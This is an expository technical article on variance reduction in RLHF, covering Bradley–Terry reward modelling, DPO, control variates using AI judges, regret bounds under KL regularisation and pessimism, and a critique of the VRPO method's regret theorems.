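# Variance reduction in RLHF: reward estimates, policy estimates and regret bounds

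## How RLHF learns from comparisons, and where its estimates get their noise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact, because people can usually say which of two answers is better even when they can't define a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

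Human judgments cost money, and two people shown the same pair of answers may disagree. If a second team repeated the collection, it would get somewhat different labels, a different reward model and a different final language model. Variance reduction uses statistical techniques to shrink these differences without a matching increase in labels. Where these techniques can be applied depends on the pipeline.

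### From comparisons to rewards

Each data point is a comparison with four parts: a prompt X, two responses Y1 and Y2, and a label Z. Z is 1 if the annotator prefers Y1 and 0 if they prefer Y2. The model that generated the responses is called the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; for a language model, the actions are responses. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the same data format but reverse the coding of Z. They point out that developers often know π_ref exactly, because it is the model they are about to fine-tune. Developers can then generate as many more responses from it as they like, but these responses have no labels.

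Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(Z = 1 | X, Y1, Y2) = σ(r(X, Y1) − r(X, Y2)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If Y1 has reward 1.2 and Y2 has reward 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and people choose Y1 about 69% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves that percentage the same, because the difference is still 0.8.

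Developers fit a reward model r_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, by minimising the average cross-entropy loss over the comparisons. With p for the probability that the model gives to Y1 winning, the loss on one comparison is

ℓ = −Z log p − (1 − Z) log(1 − p).

At p = 0.69, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picks Y1 and 1.17 if they pick Y2. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference is p − Z, so a label for Y1 pushes the estimated difference up with weight 0.31 and a label for Y2 pushes it down with weight 0.69. If people actually choose Y1 69% of the time, these pushes cancel on average. But each comparison contributes only one of the two, so over a few thousand comparisons they cancel only approximately.

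The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues note that it assumes, among other things, that preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), which experiments on human choice contradict. Even where the model holds, the network r_θ may be unable to represent the true reward. In either case, no value of θ reproduces the true preference probabilities, which statisticians call misspecification.

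### Two routes to a policy

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[r_θ(X, Y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those people labelled. Practitioners usually optimize this objective with a policy-gradient algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well.

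This maximisation has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from it:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / W(x).

W(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with the rewards 1.2 and 0.4 from before. At β = 1, the best policy gives the better response with probability 0.69. At β = 0.1, the reward difference counts ten times as much and the probability is 0.9997. For a real language model, nobody can compute W(x), because it is a sum over every possible response.

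Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log W(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the W(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model. With Yw for the response the annotator preferred and Yl for the other,

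ℓ_DPO = −log σ(β log[π_θ(Yw | X)/π_ref(Yw | X)] − β log[π_θ(Yl | X)/π_ref(Yl | X)]).

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response, Yw, and halved that of the other. The implied reward difference is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.139, so the policy implies that people prefer Yw 53.5% of the time.

Ye and colleagues call the first route two-stage optimization and the second one-stage. Both fit the same kind of likelihood to the same labels, so an unlucky batch of annotators harms both. The two-stage route also samples responses during policy training, which adds randomness that DPO avoids. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward model can therefore overrate every response to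 a prompt by the same amount without harm, because only errors in the reward differences between those responses matter.

### Measures of error

An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses (Y1) to the reference policy's (Y2). An obvious estimator is the new policy's share of wins in 100 labelled comparisons.

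An estimator's bias is its average value over many imagined repetitions of the data collection, minus the true value. If the true win rate is 60%, the share of wins among random annotators also averages 60%, so it has no bias. An AI judge, a language model that supplies preferences in place of a person, might average 70% however many pairs it scores, which is a bias of 10 percentage points.

Variance is the average squared distance between the estimate and its average over those repetitions. For the share of wins in 100 comparisons, it is 0.6 × 0.4/100 = 0.0024, or a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The judge's average over a very large number of pairs has almost no variance.

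Mean squared error (MSE) is variance plus squared bias, which is 0.0024 for the 100 human labels and 0.1² = 0.01 for the judge. With fewer than 24 labels, the biased judge would be the better estimator. With more than 24, the human labels have the lower error, and the gap widens as labels are added. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, found the same pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models. The error of the human average shrank towards zero as labels accumulated, while the error from using GPT-4 as the only judge stayed high. "Unbiased" here means faithful to the preferences of the people who voted, which may differ from other people's.

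The remaining two measures concern the policy, and "regret" alone can mean either one. The suboptimality gap is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy learned from a fixed dataset. In the example with rewards 1.2 and 0.4, a policy that always gives the better response earns 1.2 on average and one that gives it 90% of the time earns 1.12, so the gap is 0.08. Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all rounds of online learning, where the system keeps collecting comparisons and improving as it runs. A learner that gives the better response 50%, then 70%, then 90% of the time has gaps of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.08, and a cumulative regret of 0.72.

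### Four sources of noise

The estimates vary from one repetition to the next because chance enters at four points: which prompts were in the dataset, which responses the policies happened to produce, how the annotator happened to answer, and which responses the training algorithm samples while it adjusts the policy. The law of total variance separates the first three. Write P for the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers Y1 in a particular pair. Then

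Var(Z) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P).

The first term is label noise, the disagreement that remains when the prompt and both responses are fixed. The second is the variation between pairs. Applying the law again splits the second term into variation between prompts and variation between responses to the same prompt.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts. The new policy's response wins with probability 0.9 or 0.7 on the first prompt and 0.5 or 0.3 on the second, depending on which responses are sampled, with both values equally likely for each prompt. The overall win rate is 0.6, and the variance of one label is 0.24. Label noise accounts for 0.19 of that variance, the difference between prompts for 0.04, and the variation among responses to the same prompt for only 0.01. The proportions vary with the task in practice, but label noise should account for a large share whenever many pairs are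 closely matched.

| Source of noise | More human labels | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn | Help, if they go to new prompts | Helps if a model can score unlabelled prompts |
| Responses sampled | Help, if they go to new pairs | Helps if a model can score the new responses |
| Annotator's answer | Help | Does not help |
| Sampling in policy training | Do not help | Helps, through larger batches of sampled responses |

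With a fixed number of labels, labeling new pairs is better than relabeling old ones. In the example, 300 labels on 300 pairs give the win rate a variance of 0.24/300 = 0.0008. Three labels on each of 100 pairs give (0.05 + 0.19/3)/100 = 0.0011, because the repeats reduce only the label noise.

Where no annotators are needed, more computation can remove much of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law to benchmarks that a program grades, and splits the noise into a part from the draw of questions and a part from the model answering the same question differently each time. If the model answers each of N questions K times, the variance of its average score is (question variance + answer variance/K)/N. Raising K shrinks only the answer part, which is often the larger. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair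 tasks, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of the standard error from the answers. By Wang's calculation, averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error to about 0.24 of what the answers alone contribute with one answer per question.

RLHF cannot do this directly because a person must judge each new pair of responses, whereas a program can grade 36 answers at almost no cost. The same person also cannot give 36 independent judgments of one pair because, as Wang notes, people remember their first judgment. Generated responses are useful in preference learning only when a model judges them in place of the annotator, and then the quality of that model matters.

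Reward learning averages the gradient of the loss, the vector of slopes that the optimiser uses to update θ. The law of total variance also applies to this gradient. If the reward model is correctly specified and θ has its true value, the gradient averages to zero within every pair, so the between-pairs term vanishes and only label noise remains. Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), the method of Ye and colleagues, aims to reduce the between-pairs term that survives under misspecification.

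### Control variates

Many of the techniques in this field are versions of one device from simulation studies. Let A be a noisy quantity whose mean is wanted, and C another quantity that is correlated with A and has a known mean. Replace A with

A_λ = A − λ(C − E[C]).

The bracket averages to zero, so A_λ has the same mean as A for any fixed λ. Its variance is

Var(A_λ) = Var(A) − 2λ Cov(A, C) + λ² Var(C),

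which is smallest at λ = Cov(A, C)/Var(C). There it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(A), where ρ is the correlation between A and C. C is called the control variate. In words: if C came out higher than its known mean in this sample, A probably did too, and the formula takes off the expected excess.

In the win-rate example, A is the human label Z and C is the score of an AI judge. Suppose the judge's scores are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on the four kinds of pair, where people choose Y1 with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The judge is mediocre, and its average score is 0.7 when the true win rate is 0.6. Its scores have a covariance of 0.06 with the human label and a variance of 0.09, so the best λ is 2/3 and ρ² is 1/6. The variance of one label drops from 0.24 to 0.20, so 500 labels now give as precise an estimate as 600 did without the correction. If the new policy won 64% of a batch of labelled pairs,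 and the judge's average on those pairs was 0.73 instead of its usual 0.70, the corrected estimate is 0.64 − (2/3) × 0.03 = 0.62. The judge's bias doesn't affect the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's average on the batch and its usual average. A badly chosen λ can increase the variance, which would rise to 0.36 at λ = 2.

In practice, E[C] and the best λ are unknown. Zhou and colleagues estimate E[C] by running the judge on all the pairs, labelled or not, and estimate λ from the labelled ones. Reusing the labels for λ introduces a small bias, which was negligible in their experiments. Estimating E[C] also adds variance. If the judge scores n pairs and people label a random k of them, the variance at the best λ is Var(Z) × [(1 − ρ²)/k + ρ²/n]. The full reduction in variance therefore requires n to be much larger than k, which takes more computation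 but no more human labels.

The measured savings are modest. On Chatbot Arena, Zhou and colleagues found that using GPT-4 as the control variate saved 12.2% of the human labels on average, and that ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, saved just as much. Fine-tuning Skywork, another 8-billion-parameter model, on human votes about other language models raised its saving from 8.3% to 24.8%. On the smaller MT-Bench dataset, no judge saved more than 12.6%. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, the error fell by almost exactly the amount that ρ² predicted, so a developer can forecast the saving from a small pilot batch.

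Better judges may not raise these figures much. A judge's score is based on the prompt and the responses, not on which annotator labels them or that annotator's mood. The score can therefore track P but not the label noise around P, so ρ² cannot exceed Var(P)/Var(Z). In the worked example that limit is 0.05/0.24, about 21%, even for a judge that predicted every preference probability exactly. Zhou and colleagues do not split their label variance this way, so it is unclear how much of the missing saving is due to poor judges and how much to human disagreement.

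### Reward variance is a different quantity

The RLHF literature also uses "reward variance" for the spread of the scores that one fixed reward model gives to one policy's responses. If a policy gives responses with rewards 1.2 and 0.4 equally often, its reward variance is 0.16, even if those rewards are known perfectly. Estimator variance, by contrast, measures how much the values 1.2 and 0.4 would change if the labels were collected again.

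Low variance is good in an estimate but can be harmful in the rewards a policy's responses receive. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when a reward model barely separates the responses a policy is likely to give, the training objective is nearly flat and policy-gradient training is slow. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. The bound holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

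They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using another reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human preferences. One of their reward models ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.111. It raised the true reward more slowly than models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had reward variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These results come from only a handful of models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. The advantage of higher variance is also only in speed, and with longer training, the true reward under an inaccurate model levels off sooner and can fall.

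Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them, for a reason that also applies to estimator variance. Halving every estimated reward divides both variances by four without changing the ranking of responses. If β is unchanged, it affects the policy in the same way as doubling the KL penalty.

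## How the variance of a reward estimate becomes regret

Developers reduce noise in the reward model to get a better policy. How much the policy improves depends on which errors remain in the reward, and on whether regret is calculated for one particular problem or for the worst problem the assumptions allow. For one particular problem, regret is proportional to the variance of the reward estimate. In the worst case, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so the same cut in variance reduces regret by a smaller fraction.

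### The first-order term vanishes

Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̂ the estimate, and h = θ̂ − θ* the error. R(θ̂) is the regret of the policy that would be best if θ̂ were the truth. This regret is zero at θ̂ = θ* and can't be negative anywhere, so θ* is a minimum and the slope of R there is zero. The Taylor expansion around θ* therefore starts at second order:

R(θ* + h) ≈ R(θ*) + ∇R(θ*)ᵀh + ½ hᵀGh = ½ hᵀGh,

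where G is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ*. Halving a small error quarters the regret.

The next step is to average over imagined repetitions of the data collection. Since hᵀGh equals trace(G·hhᵀ), only the average of hhᵀ matters, and that average is Var(θ̂) plus the bias vector times its own transpose. When the reward model is correct and the developer fits it by maximum likelihood to n comparisons, the variance is of order 1/n. The bias is also of order 1/n, but it enters squared, so it contributes only 1/n². For large n this leaves

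E[R(θ̂)] ≈ ½ trace(G·Var(θ̂)).

### Policy curvature

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, work out G for a KL-regularised policy. They assume that the reward is linear, r_θ(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of d numbers describing the response. They write τ for the weight of the KL penalty, which appeared above as β, and they measure regret on the whole regularised objective, penalty included. If θ were the true parameter, the best attainable value of that objective would be

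F(θ) = τ E_x log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(θᵀφ(x, y)/τ).

The slope of F at θ is the average feature vector of the responses that the policy π_θ gives.

Suppose the developer deploys π_θ̂ and the true parameter is θ*. The policy's KL penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, and its expected reward is linear in them. Its true value therefore lies on the straight line (in d dimensions, the plane) that touches F at θ̂. The regret is the gap between F and this tangent:

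R(θ̂) = F(θ*) − F(θ̂) − ∇F(θ̂)ᵀ(θ* − θ̂) = τ E_x KL(π_θ̂ ‖ π_θ*).

For small errors the gap depends on how sharply F bends. As θ changes, the probability of response y changes at the rate π_θ(y | x)(φ(x, y) − φ̄)/τ, where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector for that prompt. Differentiating the slope of F once more gives

G = (1/τ) E_x Cov_{y∼π_θ*}[φ(x, y)].

Du and colleagues call this matrix the policy curvature. It gives weight to reward errors that would change the policy's choice among responses it is likely to produce. Features that depend only on the prompt have zero covariance, so they get no weight.

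The smallest useful example has one prompt and two responses. People prefer the better response with probability 0.75, so the reward gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The reference policy produces each response with probability 0.5, and τ = 0.5. We set φ to 1 for the better response and 0 for the other, so θ is the reward gap.

- The best regularised policy gives the better response with probability σ(ln 3/0.5) = 9/10.
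- The variance of φ under that policy is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so G = 0.09/0.5 = 0.18.
- One label carries Fisher information 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 about θ, so Var(θ̂) = 1/(0.1875n) = 5.33/n.
- The expected regret is ½ × 0.18 × 5.33/n = 0.48/n.

With 100 labels, the standard error of the gap is 0.23 and the predicted regret is 0.0048. The exact formula gives a regret of 0.0037 if the estimate is one standard error too high and 0.0061 if it is one standard error too low. These two values average 0.0049, so the approximation is already good.

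The same calculation for other preference probabilities shows that a noisy estimate need not be a costly one.

| People who prefer the better response | Policy's probability of giving it | G | Var(θ̂) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a tie) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0/n | 1.00/n |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.3/n | 0.48/n |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.0055 | 21.1/n | 0.058/n |

The 95% pair has about four times the variance of the 75% pair and about an eighth of its regret. Nearly everyone gives the same answer on the 95% pair, so the labels give little information about the size of the gap, but the policy hardly changes whether the gap is 2.5 or 3.5. A method that concentrated on the largest variances would therefore focus on the pair that contributes less regret. Du and colleagues use the weighted quantity ½ trace(G·Var) to decide which pairs to label, and prove that it gives a lower bound on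 the regret any estimator can achieve near a given θ.

The tie has the highest regret in the table even though the two responses are equally good. All of this regret is KL penalty, because the policy moves away from the reference in response to an estimated reward difference that is only noise. The suboptimality gap, which counts reward alone, would be zero. For the 75% pair, the suboptimality gap is larger than the regret. Even a policy trained on the exact reward gives the worse response a tenth of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.1 × ln 3 = 0.11 however many labels are collected. The KL penalty causes this gap, and the regularised regret doesn't count it.

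A smaller τ increases regret on close pairs and reduces it on clear ones. At τ = 0.1, regret on the tie rises to 5/n, while regret on the 75% pair falls almost to zero because the policy almost always gives the better response.

### Why the worst case shrinks more slowly

Without a KL penalty, the policy simply gives the response with the higher estimated reward, and it flips from one response to the other as the estimated gap passes zero. If the true gap Δ is small, the standard error of its estimate is about 2/√n. The policy loses Δ whenever the estimate has the wrong sign, so the expected loss is about

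Δ × Φ(−Δ√n/2),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For any fixed Δ this falls faster than 1/n, because wrong signs soon become very rare. But a worst-case bound must also hold for the hardest Δ at each n. That is about 1.5/√n, where the loss is 0.34/√n. With 100 labels the hardest gap is 0.15 and the loss is 0.034. With 400 labels the hardest gap is 0.075 and the loss is 0.017. Four times the data only halves the loss, because the larger dataset faces a closer pair.

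The KL penalty makes the policy's probability change gradually over a range of reward gaps about τ wide, instead of flipping abruptly. The quadratic relation holds once the standard error is well below τ. For a tied pair, this requires n to be much larger than 4/τ², which is 16 labels at τ = 0.5 and 400 at τ = 0.1. With a very weak penalty and few labels, the worst-case analysis is more realistic.

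| | Regret near a given θ | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Size | ½ trace(G·Var), of order d/(τn) | of order √(d/n) |
| Effect of halving the variance | falls by 50% | falls by 29% |
| Labels needed to halve it | twice as many | four times as many |

Halving the variance of a reward estimate halves a regret bound that is proportional to the variance, but reduces a bound proportional to the standard deviation by only about 29%, because √0.5 ≈ 0.71. How much a reported variance reduction improves the regret guarantee therefore depends on which kind of bound the paper uses.

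### Coverage and pessimism

The standard worst-case analysis for a fixed dataset is due to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They too assume Bradley–Terry preferences and linear rewards. Their argument begins with a region that contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. Let Σ be the average, over the comparisons, of the feature difference φ(X, Y1) − φ(X, Y2) times its own transpose. The region is the set of all θ for which

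√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ)] ≤ f, with f = C √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

Here C is a universal constant, B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The region is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions along which the compared responses differed more often.

Zhu and colleagues then score each policy π by its lowest expected reward anywhere in the ellipsoid. That score is the estimated value minus f times the width of the ellipsoid in the direction of the policy's average features. They choose the policy π̂ with the highest score, an approach called pessimism. Write J(π) for a policy's true value and Ĵ(π) for its pessimistic score. If θ* is in the ellipsoid, the bound takes three steps:

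1. J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂), because the score never exceeds the true value.
2. J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), because π̂ has the highest score.
3. J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ≤ 2f × (width in the direction of π*), because the true and estimated values of π* differ by at most f times that width.

Regret is now linear in the error, and f is of order √(d/n). The best policy is the only policy left in the bound, so the data need to cover only the kinds of responses it gives. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When coverage is limited to a fixed level, no method can guarantee regret below a constant times √(d/n) on every problem.

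Pessimism is necessary for this guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward has expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret falls as 1/√n. For a simpler example, suppose annotators compare responses A and B a thousand times but compare A and C only once. A is the best response, and people prefer it to C 75% of the time. With probability 0.25, C wins its single comparison. The maximum-likelihood estimate of C's reward is then as high as the model allows, and the policy gives C every time. The expected loss is at least 0.25 × ln 3 ≈ 0.27, and neither another million comparisons of A with B nor a variance reduction method that sharpened the estimate for A and B would reduce it. The pessimistic policy avoids C because the ellipsoid is very wide in the direction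 of C's reward relative to A's.

The quadratic relation holds only if information accumulates in every direction where G is not zero. It therefore does not apply to this example, where the variance of C's reward never shrinks.

Such an ellipsoid is hard to compute for a neural network with billions of parameters. Zhu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. How well it does this depends on τ. Suppose the reference policy gives A half the time and C once in a thousand times, and the estimate wrongly puts C's reward 3 above A's. The odds of C against A then rise from 1 to 500 to about 1 to 25 at τ = 1, and to about 4 to 5 at τ = 0.5.

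Value-incentivized preference optimization, which Cen and colleagues published in 2024, is pessimistic without explicitly estimating uncertainty. For a fixed dataset, the developer fits the reward by minimising the usual loss plus α times the highest regularised value that any policy could attain under that reward. Among rewards that fit the labels about equally well, this picks one for which that highest value is lower. The average reward under a fixed policy, such as the reference, has to stay at zero, since otherwise subtracting a constant from every reward would lower that value.

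In the example with A, B and C, setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives two limits. C's single win can raise C's probability above the reference level by at most 1/α, and the extra term can move the fitted preference between A and B away from the observed share of wins by at most α/1000. At α = 20, these limits are 5 and 2 percentage points. The correction is weak where there are many labels and strong where there are few, as it would have been with the ellipsoid.

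Zhu and colleagues' bound contains the factor 1/γ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^m + e^(−m)) is the variance P(1 − P) of a label when two rewards differ by m. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The factor 1/γ is about 10 for m = 2, 150 for m = 5 and 22,000 for m = 10. The pairwise theorem sets m to LB, where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. Two rewards can differ by twice that, and the paper's later theorem for rankings split into pairs uses 2LB.

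Real estimates are unlikely to be that bad. The proof treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as possible, and it doesn't account for the lower label noise in lopsided comparisons. Even if every pair had a gap of 5, the large-sample standard error would scale with √150, about 12, rather than 150. The bound is therefore much more useful for its dependence on d, n and coverage than for predicting regret.

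The radius f comes from a worst-case inequality for the maximum-likelihood estimate and contains no measured variance. Showing that another estimator is less noisy therefore doesn't establish the 29% improvement without a proof that its radius is correspondingly smaller.

### Does DPO learn faster than a reward model?

The difference between the two rates has led to a puzzling comparison of two-stage RLHF with DPO. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume linear rewards with d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. They also assume that each method finds the exact optimum of its objective. Leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, they obtain these rates for the suboptimality gap:

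- reward learning followed by policy optimization: √(d_R/n), plus a regularisation term;
- DPO: d_P/(τn), plus a regularisation term.

The regularisation term is the reward lost by staying near the reference policy, and it is at most τ times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference.

Suppose both dimensions are 100 and there are 10,000 comparisons. The first rate is then 0.1, while DPO's rate is 0.02 at τ = 0.5 and 0.2 at τ = 0.05. Because τ can't go to zero in DPO, Nika and colleagues balance DPO's two terms by setting τ to about √(d_P/n), which makes its rate √(d_P/n) too. At this τ, the standard error of the rewards is about as large as τ itself, which is the point where the quadratic relation stops being reliable.

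If the policy and the reward model use the same features, DPO's implied reward, τ log(π_θ/π_ref), ranges over the same linear functions as the reward model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO and RLHF also minimise the same loss on the same labels, so they arrive at the same policy unless a limit on the size of the parameters prevents it. In the two-response example, both have a regret of 0.48/n. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO has lower regret at a fixed τ when n is large, but this algebra suggests otherwise.

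The difference in rates comes from the proofs. For DPO, Nika and colleagues use the curvature of the regularised objective to get a 1/n rate. For reward learning, they use the ellipsoid argument and take the lower bound from Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which has no KL penalty. Du and colleagues' analysis gives a 1/n rate for reward learning too when the regret is regularised.

The comparison of dimensions is more convincing. With τ tuned, the rates are √(d_R/n) for reward learning and √(d_P/n) for policy learning. If the reward were described by 100 features and the policy by 400, the bound for reward learning would be half the bound for policy learning. Nika and colleagues expect such differences mainly in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

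Nika and colleagues also consider rewards that no linear function can reproduce. If the best linear approximation is off by at most ε, reward learning can incur up to 2ε of extra regret, however large n is. For DPO, the extra regret is the smaller of 2ε and a term of order τ times the KL divergence between the best regularised policy and its closest approximation in the policy class. The second term shrinks as τ falls, provided the divergence stays bounded. That is a strong requirement, because the best regularised policy becomes more extreme as τ falls. They report no experiments and call for large-scale tests of their predictions.

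### VRPO's regret theorem

Ye and colleagues use the quadratic expansion to argue that VRPO, which lowers the variance of θ̂ under misspecification, also leads to a better policy. Let θ̄ be the parameter that would fit the preferences best with unlimited data, and let J(θ) be the expected true reward of the policy that θ induces. Their Theorem 6.3 states that

E[R(θ̂)] = R(θ̄) + trace(Var(θ̂)·(−∇²J(θ̄))) + a remainder of order n^(−3/2).

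R(θ̄) is the regret due to misspecification, which is the same with and without VRPO. The trace term is smaller with VRPO if −∇²J(θ̄) has no negative eigenvalues, because VRPO's covariance matrix is smaller in every direction, up to lower-order terms. The theorem omits a factor of ½ that appears in its proof, which doubles the apparent size of the trace term but does not change which method has the smaller one.

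A bigger problem is that the first-order term vanishes only if θ̄ maximises J. Condition B2 requires this, although "maximizer" is misprinted there as "minimizer". So the parameter that best predicts people's choices must also be the one whose policy earns the most reward.

The condition fails even for a correct reward model if J is defined as reward alone. In the two-response example, J = ln 3 × σ(θ/0.5), which keeps rising as the gap θ grows past its true value of ln 3, because exaggerating the gap makes the policy give the better response more often. The slope of J at the true value is 0.20. Maximum likelihood overestimates the gap by 1.33/n on average, which lowers the regret by 0.26/n, while the variance term raises it by 0.84/n. The theorem leaves out the effect of this overestimate, although both effects are of order 1/n.

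Adding the KL penalty to J repairs the correct case, since the true reward then does give the best policy. It doesn't repair the misspecified case, as the equations that define the two optima show. Write P for the true preference probability of a pair and p_θ for the model's. The best fit satisfies

E[(P − p_θ)(φ(X, Y1) − φ(X, Y2))] = 0, over pairs from the reference policy,

while the best regularised policy satisfies

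E_x Cov[φ(x, y), r*(x, y) − r_θ(x, y)] = 0, over responses from π_θ itself,

where r* is the true reward. Both equations require the model's errors to be uncorrelated with the features. But the first measures errors in probabilities, on responses the old model gives, and the second measures errors in reward, on responses the new model gives. If the model has no errors, the same θ solves both. Otherwise they agree only by coincidence. VRPO reduces variance only when the model is misspecified, so B2 is least plausible in the one case where the theorem would promise an improvement.

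Ye and colleagues acknowledge that B2 is restrictive and offer a Theorem 3′ without it. This version adds a first-order term b, which is the slope of J times the estimator's bias, with the sign reversed. They claim that |b| is no larger for VRPO because its variance is no larger, but this doesn't follow. By the proof's argument, b equals trace(K·Var(θ̂)) to leading order, where K is a weighted sum of matrices of second derivatives, one for each component of the loss gradient. A smaller covariance guarantees a smaller |b| only if K's eigenvalues all have the same sign, and nothing ensures that. For example, with two parameters and a diagonal K with entries 1 and −1, b is 0 when both variances are 1/n, but reducing the second variance to 0.5/n raises b to 0.5/n. The proof also replaces the random second derivatives of the loss with their averages, which drops another bias term of order 1/n.

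Away from a maximum of J, the matrix −∇²J(θ̄) in the trace term can also have negative eigenvalues, and noise in those directions lowers the average regret. For example, consider a reward model whose only feature is length. Each prompt has a long and a short response, and the reference policy gives both equally often. On 75% of prompts, people prefer the long response 70% of the time. On the other 25%, they prefer it only 5% of the time. Overall the long response wins 53.75% of comparisons, so the fitted gap θ̄ is 0.15 in its favour, and at τ = 0.5 the policy gives the long response 57% of the time. But the true gaps are 0.85 on the first group of prompts and −2.94 on the second, which average −0.10, so a policy that can't tell the groups apart should prefer short responses.

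Here the fitted policy favours the worse option, and random error on average moves it back towards even odds. With the bias included, the noise lowers the expected suboptimality gap by about 0.022/n, so halving the variance would raise the gap by about 0.011/n.

This example shows that lower variance alone can't guarantee lower regret under misspecification, so evidence that VRPO improves policies has to come from experiments. The effect is minute, and the example doesn't show that VRPO usually makes policies worse. Variance also matters less here than misspecification. Even with unlimited data, the length-only model has a suboptimality gap of 0.69 relative to a policy that suits its answer to each prompt, and only a better reward model would reduce that gap.

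## Reducing variance in reward learning with a second preference model

VRPO, the method of Ye and colleagues, is designed to lower the variance of a misspecified reward model without new human labels. It uses two models of the same comparisons. The main model is the one the developer wants to keep, either a reward model or, under DPO, the policy itself. The auxiliary preference model only predicts how often people would choose Y1 over Y2. It can take both responses together as input and need not give either a score, so it can represent cyclic preferences, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

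VRPO uses the auxiliary model only while fitting the main one. The auxiliary model can't replace the main one, even if it is more accurate, because the usual policy-gradient step requires a score for each response, and DPO requires the preference probability to come from the policy's own probabilities.

### The three-term loss

The developer first fits the auxiliary model to the labelled comparisons. Write q for the probability it gives to Y1 winning. The developer then fits the main model by minimising

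L(θ) = L_label(θ) − L_same(θ) + L_new(θ).

Each term is an average of the usual cross-entropy loss, where p is the main model's probability that Y1 wins and a value z replaces the label. The terms differ in which pairs they average over and in what they use for z.

| Term | Pairs | Value of z |
|---|---|---|
| L_label | Labelled pairs | Human label Z |
| L_same | The same labelled pairs | Auxiliary probability q |
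| L_new | New pairs that π_ref generates for the same prompts | Auxiliary probability q |

L_label is the usual loss. L_same is the expected value of that loss if annotators answered as the auxiliary model predicts. L_new is this expected loss averaged over all pairs the reference policy could have produced for the same prompts. No annotator sees the new pairs.

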